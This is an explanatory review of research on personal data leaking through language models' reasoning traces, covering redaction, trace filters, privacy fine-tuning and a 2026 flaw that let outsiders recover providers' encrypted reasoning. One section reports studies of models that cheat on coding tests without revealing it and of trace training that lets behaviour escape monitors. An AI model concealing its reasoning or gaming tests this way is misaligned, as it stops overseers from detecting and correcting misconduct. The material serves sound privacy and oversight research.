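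A developer could avoid the loss of utility by letting the model work from the original trace and redacting only the copy that an overseer receives. But the original would still exist, so the model could reveal its contents in an answer, or an attacker could obtain it. RANA also needs a detector that reads the full trace. If another company runs that detector, the redaction itself sends the user's data to a new recipient. OpenAI ran it in this experiment, but the users were invented, so nobody was harmed.

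The detector can also miss personal data. *Safer Reasoning Traces* compared several kinds of detector, from simple rules to large models, and found that none was best overall. The two strongest had trouble with some models' styles of reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1's.

Puerto and colleagues tested how well RANA could work with a perfect detector by giving the program a list of the secrets to remove. In a test where users need a password to obtain confidential information, Qwen3 8B's overall privacy score rose from 41 to almost 100, but the share of users with the right password who got the information fell from 80% to 71%. On a set of general conversations, the same model's answers lost almost no quality. Redaction seems to harm answers most when they have to contain what the program removes. The booking assistant would be such a case, since the restaurant needs to know about the allergy.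 Its developer could at least use the user's profile as a list of what to remove, but no such list exists for the contents of her email.

### Closed models and secrets that nobody wrote down

Because Green and colleagues tested only open models, their results might not apply to the products most people use. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) included some closed models. Its 500 scenarios, written with the help of GPT-4o, each contain a secret, a password, and an instruction to reveal the secret only to users who supply the password. When users asked for the secret without giving the password, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never leaked either one in its answers. But the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned. In one scenario, the secret was the title of a campfire story, and the summary included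 both the title and the password in an explanation of why the model couldn't share them.

Summarising a trace therefore doesn't reliably remove sensitive material from it. If a restaurant chain's booking assistant knows which regulars get the window tables, both its traces and their summaries could reveal this.

The instructions in those scenarios did not mention the trace, so a model could reasonably treat it as private. Puerto and colleagues later repeated the test with a rule that explicitly covered reasoning. Qwen3 8B scored 97 out of 100 for privacy in its answers and 13 in its traces. Microsoft's Phi-4 14B scored about 74 for both, so not every model shows the gap. On the set of general conversations, though, Phi-4's traces almost always repeated something private, while its answers seldom did. These conversations are useful evidence because they are not fictional profiles with labelled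 fields. Puerto also co-wrote *Leaky Thoughts*, so this is not a fully independent check. Puerto and colleagues mainly wanted to train models to follow instructions while reasoning. The training improved privacy considerably but often made the models worse at mathematics.

Personal data can also be harder to recognise than a name or an age. In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, an assistant prepares an employee's expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact who recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. None of these shows much by itself, but together they suggest that the employee is looking for a new job. The assistant writes this in a report to her manager.

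The benchmark has 1,000 invented tasks of this kind, in which the model can do what the user asked without stating the sensitive conclusion. With reasoning switched on, four models stated or clearly implied it in 81.4% of answers and 82.4% of traces. Of the 4,000 pairs of answers and traces, 2,855 leaked the conclusion in both places, 402 only in the answer, and 303 in neither. The other 440 leaked it only in the trace, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would have missed them.

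The rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built every task to include clues that the model could combine. The results do show that redaction can miss information the model infers. A program that compares the trace with the employee's profile would find nothing to remove, because "looking for a new job" isn't in any of her records.

### A model that leaks less and exposes more

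In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) examined whether models protect the personal data of people other than the user. In a typical scenario, a patient logs in to a hospital's portal and asks the assistant about another patient. The assistant's instructions contain three invented patient records and a strict rule against giving anyone another person's data. Each model received 630 requests in six languages. These included direct requests for the data, requests to translate or summarize the records, and requests that gave a wrong insurance number for the assistant to correct.

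Reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected data from 55% to 42%. But in another 22% of replies, the trace contained protected data that the answer withheld. In total, 65% of replies with reasoning contained protected data somewhere (figures are rounded), compared with 55% without reasoning, an increase that someone who checked only the answers would miss.

The relevant figure depends on who can read the trace. If the hospital hides it and nobody else opens it, the figure improves from 55% to 42%. For an engineer or auditor with access to the full logs, the change is from 55% to 65%. Otroshi Shahreza counts the trace as output because interfaces may display it, logs may keep it and some APIs return it in later turns.

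Other models showed quite different patterns with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Leak in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Olmo's answers look almost perfect, but half its replies exposed a patient's data when the reasoning trace is included. Gemma, a Google model, did well in both its answers and its traces, so a reasoning model can handle these requests without copying records into its trace. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, the leak rate in answers rose from 69% without reasoning to 79% with it.

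Otroshi Shahreza also tried adding the sentence "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either". It did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any model, and Qwen3 8B's rate went from 22% to 23%. This agrees with Green and colleagues' finding about placeholders. The results also give some support to their explanation that a question about a piece of data leads the model to recall it. When the user asked about opening hours or the deadline for a form, Qwen3 8B repeated protected data in at most 1% of replies. But unrelated questions did not always prevent leaks, since one small Olmo model repeated protected data in up to 32% of replies.

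Data can also remain in a trace after the record it came from is removed. In another experiment, the program removed the other patient's record after the first reply but left the earlier reasoning in the conversation. The user then asked what the assistant had found. The small Olmo model repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations. Most of the other models almost never did.

Reasoning can affect what an outsider learns even when the trace is well hidden. In one experiment, the user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis on file. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis but only 25% of those who did not, and for most of the latter it answered "no". The model had checked for a diagnosis in its trace before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal suggested that the person had one, and redacting the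 trace afterwards would not have prevented this.

### How far the results reach

The later studies support the length experiment's result for traces better than its result for answers. They repeatedly found private data in traces whose answers withheld it, but whether reasoning makes the answers themselves more private is still unclear. In the benchmark of tool-using agents, reasoning lowered the leak rate from 89.4% to 81.4% for the same four models. It also made Qwen3 8B's answers to hospital patients and others more private, but not Apertus's. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied conversations between agents, found that Qwen models generally leaked more with reasoning than without, though one pair of small models showed that reasoning alone does not determine how much a model leaks.

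Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented people. That protects real people and lets researchers know exactly which data is in the prompt, but a profile with 26 fields can't show what real users' logs would expose. The answer key in *Leaky Thoughts* also simplifies real life by giving one verdict for each field and situation, and the prompts assume North American norms. Green and colleagues acknowledge some debatable cases, such as telling a restaurant about a pet, which could be sensible if the restaurant allows animals. Their program looks for exact matches with the profile, so it would probably miss a trace that described the diner as in her early forties.

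Models newer than those in *Leaky Thoughts* still leak private information. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9% of 936 tasks and leaked such information in 45.0% of them. When the researchers ran each task five times, it leaked at least once in 54.1%. These figures cover the agent's actions, not its reasoning traces. OpenAI does not release those traces, so outsiders can't compare them with the model's answers, as Green and colleagues did for DeepSeek-R1.

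## Training models to reason without personal data

Telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning traces mostly failed in Green and colleagues' experiments, and RANA, which replaces the data before the model answers, made most of the models less useful. A developer could instead train a model not to write personal data in its reasoning. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) tried this on five open models in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*.

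In one of their examples, a user asked GPT-OSS-20B to announce an employee's promotion without giving his name, staff number or email address. The announcement left out all three, but the reasoning trace repeated them. At one point the model suggested a "placeholder" that was his real email address in square brackets.

### 350 examples of discreet reasoning

Das and colleagues used GPT-4o and CAMEL-AI, a toolkit for AI agents, to generate a training set of 350 questions about medical and financial matters. Each question comes with a correct answer and an example reasoning trace that leaves out sensitive details or describes them in general terms. In one example, the prompt contains a patient's record and the user asks for her address and insurance number. The trace includes the reasoning that both are protected and that the model should refuse, but not the address or number themselves. In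 another, the user asks for a patient's age, and the trace includes the age but nothing else from the record.

Das and colleagues fine-tuned each model on these examples, training it further to imitate them. They adjusted only about 0.1% to 1% of the parameters and gave the fine-tuned models a short instruction never to reveal personal data. For comparison, they gave the original models a much longer instruction and no further training. This instruction listed many kinds of personal data and told the model to replace each item with a placeholder, reason only with the placeholders, and politely refuse if a task required revealing the data.

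GPT-5.1 wrote the test prompts, which covered six situations. In some, the personal data was irrelevant to the question. In others, the model needed it, and in others, the user tried to manipulate the model into disclosing it. To measure leakage, Das and colleagues used a program to calculate the share of each trace's tokens that repeated personal data from the prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini score each trace's privacy from 0 to 100.

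| Model | Personal data in trace: original | Long prompt | Fine-tuned | Judge's privacy score: original | Long prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 93 | 99 | 97 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 60 | 80 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 67 | 80 | 92 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 85 | 99 | 90 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.2% | 4.1% | no valid figure | 78 | 97 | 82 |

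Fine-tuning removed between 73% and 99% of the personal data in the four models with a valid figure. The published reduction for QwQ is larger than the amount of personal data present before fine-tuning, so it must be an error. The judge also scored how correct and well supported the answers were. Those scores started above 97 and fell by at most 3.3 points after fine-tuning and by at most 2.4 with the long prompt.

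Whether stronger models need fine-tuning depends on how leakage is judged. When a program counted the leaks, fine-tuning worked better than prompting in all four models, and the long prompt slightly increased leakage in two of them. Das and colleagues conclude that stronger models need only a good prompt, while weaker ones need fine-tuning. The same conclusion appears in the abstract of *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

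The two measures can disagree because the program divides the number of personal-data tokens by the length of the trace. If a 400-token trace contains 20 tokens of personal data, its leakage rate is 5%. If a prompt shortens the trace to 200 tokens and 12 of them are personal data, the rate rises to 6%, even though the model has repeated less personal data. The judge also has biases, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, so neither measure establishes whether prompting is enough for a strong model.

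A blanket ban on personal data is also a poor fit for some tasks. The booking assistant has to tell the restaurant about the peanut allergy, but the short instruction forbids personal data in both the trace and the answer. The materials are inconsistent about what counts as personal data, since the long prompt lists precise ages and the training example treats an age as harmless.

### Training obedience instead of privacy

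Puerto and colleagues attributed leaks to a general weakness in following instructions, so they trained models on instructions unrelated to privacy. They had another model rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces for school-level mathematics problems to fit an instruction, for instance as a bulleted plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein. Models that learned to follow instructions in the trace then tended to get worse at following them in the answer. To avoid this, Puerto and colleagues used one small set of added weights while the model reasoned and switched to another before it answered.

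In the password test, the privacy score of Qwen3 14B's traces rose from 12 to 90. The model also gave the secret to users with the right password more often, 83% of the time instead of 73%. But its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 45% to 28%. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, became less private in the password test, with its overall score falling from 42 to 23.

The loss in mathematics is far larger than any loss in Das and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different methods and tests. Das and colleagues mostly asked questions that the original models already answered almost perfectly, so their tests may not show whether a model can still reason through a hard problem. Puerto and colleagues think the loss is partly due to their small training set and that more data could reduce it.

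### Filters that screen the trace

A developer can also filter the reasoning trace before anyone reads it, without changing the model. *Safer Reasoning Traces* compared five such filters, which it calls gatekeepers, on the output of six models. The researchers put one of 11 kinds of invented personal data in a prompt and asked the model to retrieve it step by step. They weighted mistakes by risk, so a leaked card number counted nine times as much as a leaked job title.

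| Filter | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 | Share of output still exposing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that match patterns | 41% | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32% | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| GLiNER2, a small model that labels names and other items | 56% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 | 0.2% |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a filter misses leaks or flags harmless text. The main results don't separate these errors, so they show each filter's missed leaks much more clearly than its needless removals.

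The rules are easy to inspect but brittle. The phone number rule looks for a plus sign, so it would miss a number written without one and might flag an arithmetic sum. Making rules stricter catches more leaks but blocks more harmless text. The word-frequency classifier missed the most leaks, and the study found that it performed poorly on every model. GLiNER2 missed many names and job titles but was good at finding card and social security numbers, which explains its high weighted score.

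Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall but missed some of the most sensitive ones. Its way of removing leaks was also the most drastic, because it was instructed to replace the whole response with a short notice if it found any high-risk item. With the booking assistant, a single card number would make it delete the entire trace, including any sign that a malicious web page had redirected the deposit. A judge could instead mark only the number, but it would then have to find every place the number appears.

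A filter that works for one model may fail for another. Opus's weighted score was 0.998 on output from Llama 3.3 but 0.256 on output from a DeepSeek-R1 model, while GLiNER2 never scored below 0.619. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1 rephrases data in ways that filters don't recognise. A developer would therefore have to retest its filter whenever it changed the model.

These figures can't be compared directly with Das and colleagues' results, because the requests for personal data differed between the tests. If training makes a model leave out too much, there is no original trace to recover, whereas a filter that removes too much leaves the original intact, at least until someone deletes it.

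### Why developers are reluctant to shape traces

Developers generally avoid training on the content of reasoning traces, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to produce it without changing its behavior. A booking assistant trained to keep personal data out of its reasoning might stop mentioning the user's antidepressant but still avoid wine bars because of it. The user's data would be better protected, but an overseer would lose the clearest evidence that the assistant had used her medication to choose a restaurant.

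The aims also conflict more directly. Puerto and colleagues wanted models to have more control over their reasoning traces, but in research published in March 2026, OpenAI treated such control as a risk, because an agent could appear safer than it is if it can change its reasoning when it knows someone is monitoring it.

Puerto and colleagues knew about this problem, so they trained their models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning. They expected this to be safer for monitoring but did not test whether it was.

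### Evidence that shaping traces can hide behaviour

OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations offer a way to test this. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), the full paper, scores a model by multiplying the share of cases with the behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that gets 90% of each kind right produces a score of 0.81, while one that flags everything produces a score of 0 because its second rate is zero.

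OpenAI found in two training runs that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability. This is weak evidence about privacy training, because those runs rewarded correct answers without directly training the reasoning trace, whereas privacy training shapes the trace itself. In the same evaluations, models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, so privacy training could also reduce monitorability by making traces shorter.

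The December result may also be out of date. In September 2026, Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI notes that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. Two months later, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its trace. Das and colleagues' training examples were written by other models, although 350 examples may be too few to have this effect.

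The most relevant warning comes from *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 15,000 mathematics traces rewritten in the voices of different characters. None of the traces involved hiding anything. They then gave the model a main task and a side task, and checked whether a monitor reading the trace could tell when the model had done the side task. Even when the model wasn't asked to conceal the side task, its average monitorability score fell from 0.94 before fine-tuning to 0.68 after.

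Shorter traces don't fully explain the drop in monitorability, which also appeared between traces of similar length. Lost ability doesn't explain it either, because the score counts only side tasks that the model completed. The score fell by 0.07 for side tasks that required written reasoning and by 0.16 for those the model could do without it. Prompts asking the model to be open about its reasoning restored much of the lost monitorability.

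Puerto and colleagues' training closely resembles this, with its reliance on imitation and its mathematics traces rewritten in characters' voices. So choosing imitation over reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that monitoring will still work, though their method might do less damage. When Yong and colleagues compared the two approaches using about 1,000 examples each, training on characters' voices gave models more control over their traces.

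### Evidence that training can make traces more revealing

Two studies from October 2026 show that shaping traces can also help a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained models to write traces that say more about what the model will do. Their objective is the conditional mutual information

I(output; trace | prompt),

which measures how much the trace helps to predict the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, they have the model produce several traces and outputs for one prompt. A trace scores well if it makes its own output much more probable than the other traces do. For instance, a trace saying that the first card has expired would score well if the assistant then charged the second card.

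Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on coding tests without revealing it in its trace. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write shorter traces, which made it harder to monitor. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

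Anwar and colleagues' formula suggests that privacy and monitorability need not conflict, though they did not study personal data. The user's profile is already part of the prompt, so copying her card number into the trace adds little information. "Use the second card" predicts the charge about as well. If this holds in practice, a developer might be able to train a model to write traces that are both informative and discreet.

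The other study, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to explain in their traces how an added hint, fact or incentive had influenced them. All three of the training methods they tried generally raised monitorability scores. However, they also showed that a common way of calculating such scores can be too generous. Suppose an assistant picks a certain restaurant 40% of the time, and 80% of the time when the booking site labels it a "preferred partner". The label explains at least half of the picks made with it present, which gives R = (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. If a monitor detects the label's influence in 60% of those picks, its detection rate for the picks that the label really caused lies between

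(0.6 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 20%

and 100%, because the calculation for the upper limit, 0.6 / 0.5, exceeds 1. The usual score uses only the upper limit. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and lowered the one based on the lower limit by 6.22.

How training affects the ease of detecting a model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the training encourages. Training models to control the style of their reasoning traces made behaviour harder to detect, while rewarding informative reasoning made it easier. Privacy training doesn't clearly belong to either group, because it teaches a model to leave out certain facts but not necessarily the reasons for its actions.

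### The experiment nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured monitorability before and after privacy training. Das and colleagues measured leakage and answer quality, and Puerto and colleagues measured leakage, instruction-following and accuracy. Yong and colleagues came closest, but they compared their method with Puerto and colleagues' only on how well models controlled their traces, not on what a monitor could detect.

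The experiment would be fairly easy to run. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its monitorability score. GPT-OSS-20B would be a good model to start with, because both Das and colleagues and Yong and colleagues used it. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Make three copies of the model. Leave one unchanged, fine-tune another on sanitised traces, and fine-tune the last on the same questions with the personal data left in. The last copy shows how much of any change comes from fine-tuning itself.
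2. Measure how much personal data each copy writes in its traces, and check its accuracy on hard problems as well as easy ones.
3. Run the released monitorability tests on all three with the same monitor. Compare traces of similar length, and report both the upper and lower limits that Fu and colleagues derived.
4. Add tests in which the misconduct involves personal data, such as an assistant that charges the wrong card or sends a diner's medication to an advertiser.
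5. Change one private fact in the prompt, such as the antidepressant, and see whether the choice of restaurant changes. If it does and the trace gives no sign of why, the model is using the fact without disclosing it.

If the sanitised copy did worse than the other two even on tests without personal data, privacy training would have weakened monitoring in general. If it did worse only in the fourth and fifth steps, a developer could keep the training and monitor those behaviours in other ways, such as checking every payment against the user's instructions. If all three copies scored about the same, the main objection to privacy training would be much weaker, at least for small amounts of training. Repeating the experiment with several thousand examples would be useful, since a commercial developer would probably use more than 350.

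### Redacting a copy after the monitor has read the original

A developer can avoid the risk to monitoring by redacting personal data after the monitor has read the trace. The model reasons freely, and an automated monitor reads the full trace. A filter then produces a redacted copy for the logs, the engineers and any outside auditor. The developer deletes the original, or stores it with restricted access if the monitor flagged it. This process doesn't reward the model for keeping personal data out of its trace, so it creates no pressure to hide anything.

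Das and colleagues object that redaction only moves the weak point, because an attacker can target the filter or the trace before it reaches the filter, and that the model never learns to reason privately. These are fair criticisms. Redacting a stored copy would not stop an attacker from making the model repeat its reasoning in the answer. Even the filter that caught the most leaks in *Safer Reasoning Traces* missed about 15% of them.

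Training a model to leave personal data out of its reasoning trace gives limited protection, because most of that data comes from the prompt, and anyone who can read the stored prompts already has it. The training helps mainly when someone sees the trace without the prompt. It could also help by keeping out inferences that may appear nowhere else, such as a guess that the user is depressed, though Das and colleagues' program did not count these inferences.

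Redaction and training also fail differently. A filter that misses a card number exposes one person's data to the readers of one copy. If training teaches a model to leave out its reasons, the monitor could miss misconduct in any conversation, and the developer might not notice. Given Yong and colleagues' results, a developer that relies on traces to catch misconduct has good reason to prefer redaction until someone runs the missing experiment. The case for training is stronger where nobody monitors the traces, as in a small clinic that runs an open model on its own computers and stores everything the model writes.

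Redaction can also preserve more of the evidence by replacing private details with consistent labels instead of blacking them out. If the filter changes the two card numbers to "card 1" and "card 2" and uses the same labels in the record of payments, an auditor can see that the assistant charged the wrong card without learning either number. Some investigations will still need the original. Deleting originals after a day exposes users less than keeping them for a year, but an investigator who arrives a week after an incident will then have only the redacted copy.

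## The 2026 flaw in encrypted reasoning

Redacting or deleting a trace only protects people if somebody knows where all the copies are. By 2026 developers had been saving, and sometimes publishing, encrypted copies of hidden reasoning traces that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent them. The developers couldn't read these copies, but a flaw in the protection let outsiders recover the hidden text.

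### Why users hold a copy they can't read

A language model retains nothing between requests. To continue a conversation, a developer's program normally sends the provider the whole transcript again, but the transcript doesn't include the hidden trace. Suppose the booking assistant found that the diner's first card had expired, so it held the table with her second. The diner then asks to move the booking to Saturday. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has to work out again which card to use, and may get it wrong.

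Storing the trace until the next request would cost the provider money, and some customers choose a mode in which the provider retains none of their data. So the provider encrypts the trace and sends it to the developer's program along with the answer. The program returns this encrypted block with the next request, the provider decrypts it, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning. The conversation can go on for weeks without the provider storing any of it.

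The encryption also lets the provider detect and reject any block that a developer has altered, even by one character, which stops anyone from steering the model by rewriting its reasoning. In a saved log, the block is a long string of random-looking characters, and most developers have little reason to wonder what it contains.

### From a weekend project to a fix

Matthew Green, a cryptographer (*Leaky Thoughts* has a different Green as its lead author), came across these blocks when an AI agent he was setting up produced an odd error message. He spent a weekend investigating and described the results in a blog post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, on 29 May 2026.

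He found that the providers rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other conversations, even when they were sent from a different customer's account. He inferred that each provider probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key. He suspected that the blocks held sensitive material but mostly failed to extract any, and he published partly so that someone else could try.

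Green also showed that the length of a trace can by itself reveal something about a secret the model has reasoned about. Better encryption would not fix this, because encryption hides what a trace contains but not how long it is. Similarly, Otroshi Shahreza found that a refusal can reveal a diagnosis even when nobody sees the trace.

Green reported his results to OpenAI and Anthropic before he published them. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its documentation. Green called this a fine decision, though he thought providers would do better to start "patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

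In early July, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), a mostly European group, tested the weakness in practice. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that it affected models from all three companies. The group had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of tokens the provider had billed. Across 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio of recovered to billed length was 1.00 for each provider, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the billed length. A matching length doesn't prove that every word is right, but it makes large omissions unlikely.

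The researchers informed Microsoft, Hugging Face and the providers before publishing in August. Every provider acknowledged the report, and the researchers' methods then stopped working. Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk, who wrote Panfilov and colleagues' online summary, says the providers largely fixed the flaw by checking blocks more strictly, for example by tying each one to the conversation and model that produced it.

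OpenAI's August changes left a related gap. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Xint, a company that looks for software vulnerabilities, found the gap that month, and that OpenAI closed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. OpenAI did not publicly describe the fix, and in July none of the providers had published a detailed account of its encryption, so customers have had to rely on outside researchers to learn how well the encryption works.

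### What 6,708 public sessions contained

Developers often publish complete logs of their agents' work so that others can reproduce it. This let Panfilov and colleagues study real users instead of invented ones. They collected 6,708 logged sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 traces from them.

One model flagged 8.6% of the traces as containing sensitive material, but many were false alarms, such as "YOUR_TOKEN". A second check excluded placeholders like this and found genuine secrets or personal data in 1,028 traces. These were 0.3% of all traces, but they came from 328 sessions, or 4.9% of all sessions.

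The second rate is so much higher because a session counts as leaking if any one of its traces does, and the average session had 47 traces. If leaks had been scattered at random over sessions of equal length, the share of sessions with at least one would have been

1 − (1 − 0.00326)^47 ≈ 14%.

The actual share was about a third of that, so the leaks were concentrated in fewer sessions. Affected sessions averaged three leaking traces each, as one would expect if a model with a password in its context repeats it across traces.

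The rate per session is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish a log, because people share whole sessions. About one in twenty sessions contained something that the second check classified as genuine. The rate per trace makes the risk look negligible. That rate is far below those in *Leaky Thoughts*, probably because many agent sessions consist of long stretches of ordinary programming in which nobody asks for personal details.

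Both rates are rough. The second check covered 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged traces, so the true rates could be higher if nobody examined the rest. They could also be lower, because the model doing the checking had instructions to count doubtful items as real, and to count a well-formed key even if the user said it no longer worked. The rates also include benchmark sessions, where agents handle the details of invented people.

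The paper's headline totals of 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials include benchmark sessions. Real users' sessions account for 204 of the pieces of personal data and 126 of the credentials. Adding web addresses, file locations and other technical details brings the total from real users' sessions to 704 distinct items.

| Item | Found in real users' sessions | Absent from the visible chat |
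|---|---|---|
| Names | 130 | 4 |
| Postal addresses | 36 | 5 |
| Personal emails | 30 | 3 |
| API keys | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens | 24 | 3 |
| Private keys | 7 | 0 |
| File and repository locations | 279 | 24 |
| Web addresses | 32 | 3 |
| Everything else | 71 | 9 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

An API key works like a password for a program, and whoever has it can often run up charges on the owner's account or read the owner's data. File locations, the largest category, are usually much less sensitive. The second check was supposed to reject them, but some may have got through because it could evaluate several items together.

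The last column shows what the encrypted blocks added. Anyone could already read 640 of the items in the visible part of the same log, so the flaw made little difference for those logs. The other 64 items (9%) include 16 credentials that the person publishing the log could not have found by reading it. Panfilov and colleagues argue that the 9% is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had removed every secret from the visible text. They are right about the limits of careful editing, but many of these users had not been careful with the text they could see.

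Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive data than public ones, because companies' agents handle customer records and live systems. This seems plausible, but they did not test it, and reading private logs would have been much harder to justify. Even studying public logs gave the researchers strangers' passwords and addresses. They worked in an isolated environment and report that they deleted the recovered secrets after classifying and counting them. The paper still prints several excerpts from real sessions, with parts of the secrets masked.

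### How cleaning a log can put the secrets back

The model may have brought some of the 64 hidden items into the traces from its memory, and users may have removed others from the visible text before publishing but been unable to remove them from the traces. The researchers couldn't tell how many items fell into each group, but they noticed that asking the agent to anonymise or clean up its own session repeatedly led to leaks.

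Suppose the developer of the booking assistant wants to post a log online to get help with a bug, and first asks a coding agent to remove the customers' details. As it looks for them, the agent might write in its trace that it should replace a card number in the third message and a diner's name and phone number in the seventh, quoting each one in full. It then edits the visible messages correctly. But if the saved log includes the agent's own encrypted trace, the file now ends with a list of the details the developer wanted to remove.

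Nothing in the file would alert her to the card number. A search for it would find no match, and none of the filters in *Safer Reasoning Traces* would catch it, because they all need readable text. She also can't black out the number, because she can't find it in the block and changing any part of the block would make all of it invalid. Panfilov and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI coding model wrote out in its trace the API keys it had to remove before the user published a repository.

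Green and colleagues compared this same habit to thinking of a pink elephant, but here the task makes it hard to avoid. An ordinary program that replaces known card numbers would not have the problem because it writes no trace. An agent could also do the cleaning in a separate session whose log nobody publishes.

### Four ways to protect a stored trace

Providers could keep every trace on their own servers and give the developer only a random reference number, so a published log would contain nothing to decrypt. Panfilov and colleagues consider this a robust fix, but it requires more storage and a considerably more complicated API. It also moves the risk to the provider, which would hold large numbers of traces that a court could demand or an intruder could copy. Customers who chose a provider because it retains nothing would presumably object.

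Binding avoids the need for storage. The provider ties each encrypted block to the user and conversation it came from, and rejects it anywhere else. Tying a block to a user takes little computation, since the provider already knows who is making the request and only has to compare two account numbers. This check alone would stop a stranger from using a block copied from someone else's published log.

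Tying a block to a conversation is harder, because people legitimately branch conversations, shorten them and switch to cheaper models halfway through. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain in which each block carries a tag that depends on the one before:

tag for block n+1 = H(user, session, H(trace n, salt₂), salt₁).

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the salts are extra values that go into the calculation. If someone presents the block under another account or in another session, the fingerprints don't match and the provider refuses it. The provider can require only that earlier blocks come before later ones, a rule that still works after a user removes old parts of a long conversation. Or it can choose a stricter rule, that no block is missing, but then it must recalculate all the tags that follow each removal. The researchers acknowledge that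 the chain makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

Much of the burden of strict binding falls on developers, as it does under OpenAI's rule on edited conversations. Anthropic introduced comparable limits with some of its recent models, as Xu Chao (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Developers using API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's context history, and only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some developers had to update their software as a result. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods together have reduced the data that copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. That figure measures how well the methods protect Anthropic's secrets. The company gives no matching estimate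 for users' privacy, though limiting the use of reasoning to one organisation should help there too.

Binding new blocks does not protect old ones, which may exist in any number of downloaded copies. To block those, the provider has to retire the old encryption keys and refuse every block made with them. This also cuts off customers who paused a long task and want to resume it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and get new blocks for it. A longer period gives customers more time to do this but also leaves old blocks usable for longer.

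The simplest option is for the provider to discard the reasoning trace after each turn, without storing it or sending it to anyone. Several providers offer this, and some of Alibaba's Qwen models have a setting for it. The model loses its working notes, so the booking assistant would have to work out again which card is valid. This probably matters little for a single question and more for an agent that works for hours. Overseers lose more than the model does, because although a monitor could still read the trace as the model writes it, investigators of something like the July attack on Hugging Face would have no traces to read.

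Developers can remove all encrypted blocks from a log before sharing it, which Panfilov and colleagues recommend whenever the agent had access to anything private. This takes a few lines of code and works regardless of the state of the provider's encryption. But whoever receives the log can't resume the session from the model's earlier reasoning, which matters for research runs that are expensive to repeat. Every developer who might publish a log also has to know to do this, and it comes too late for logs already online. Beurer-Kellner advises people to treat anything in those logs as exposed. Some of that information, such as the 36 postal addresses, is harder to change than an API key, which its owner can replace in a minute.

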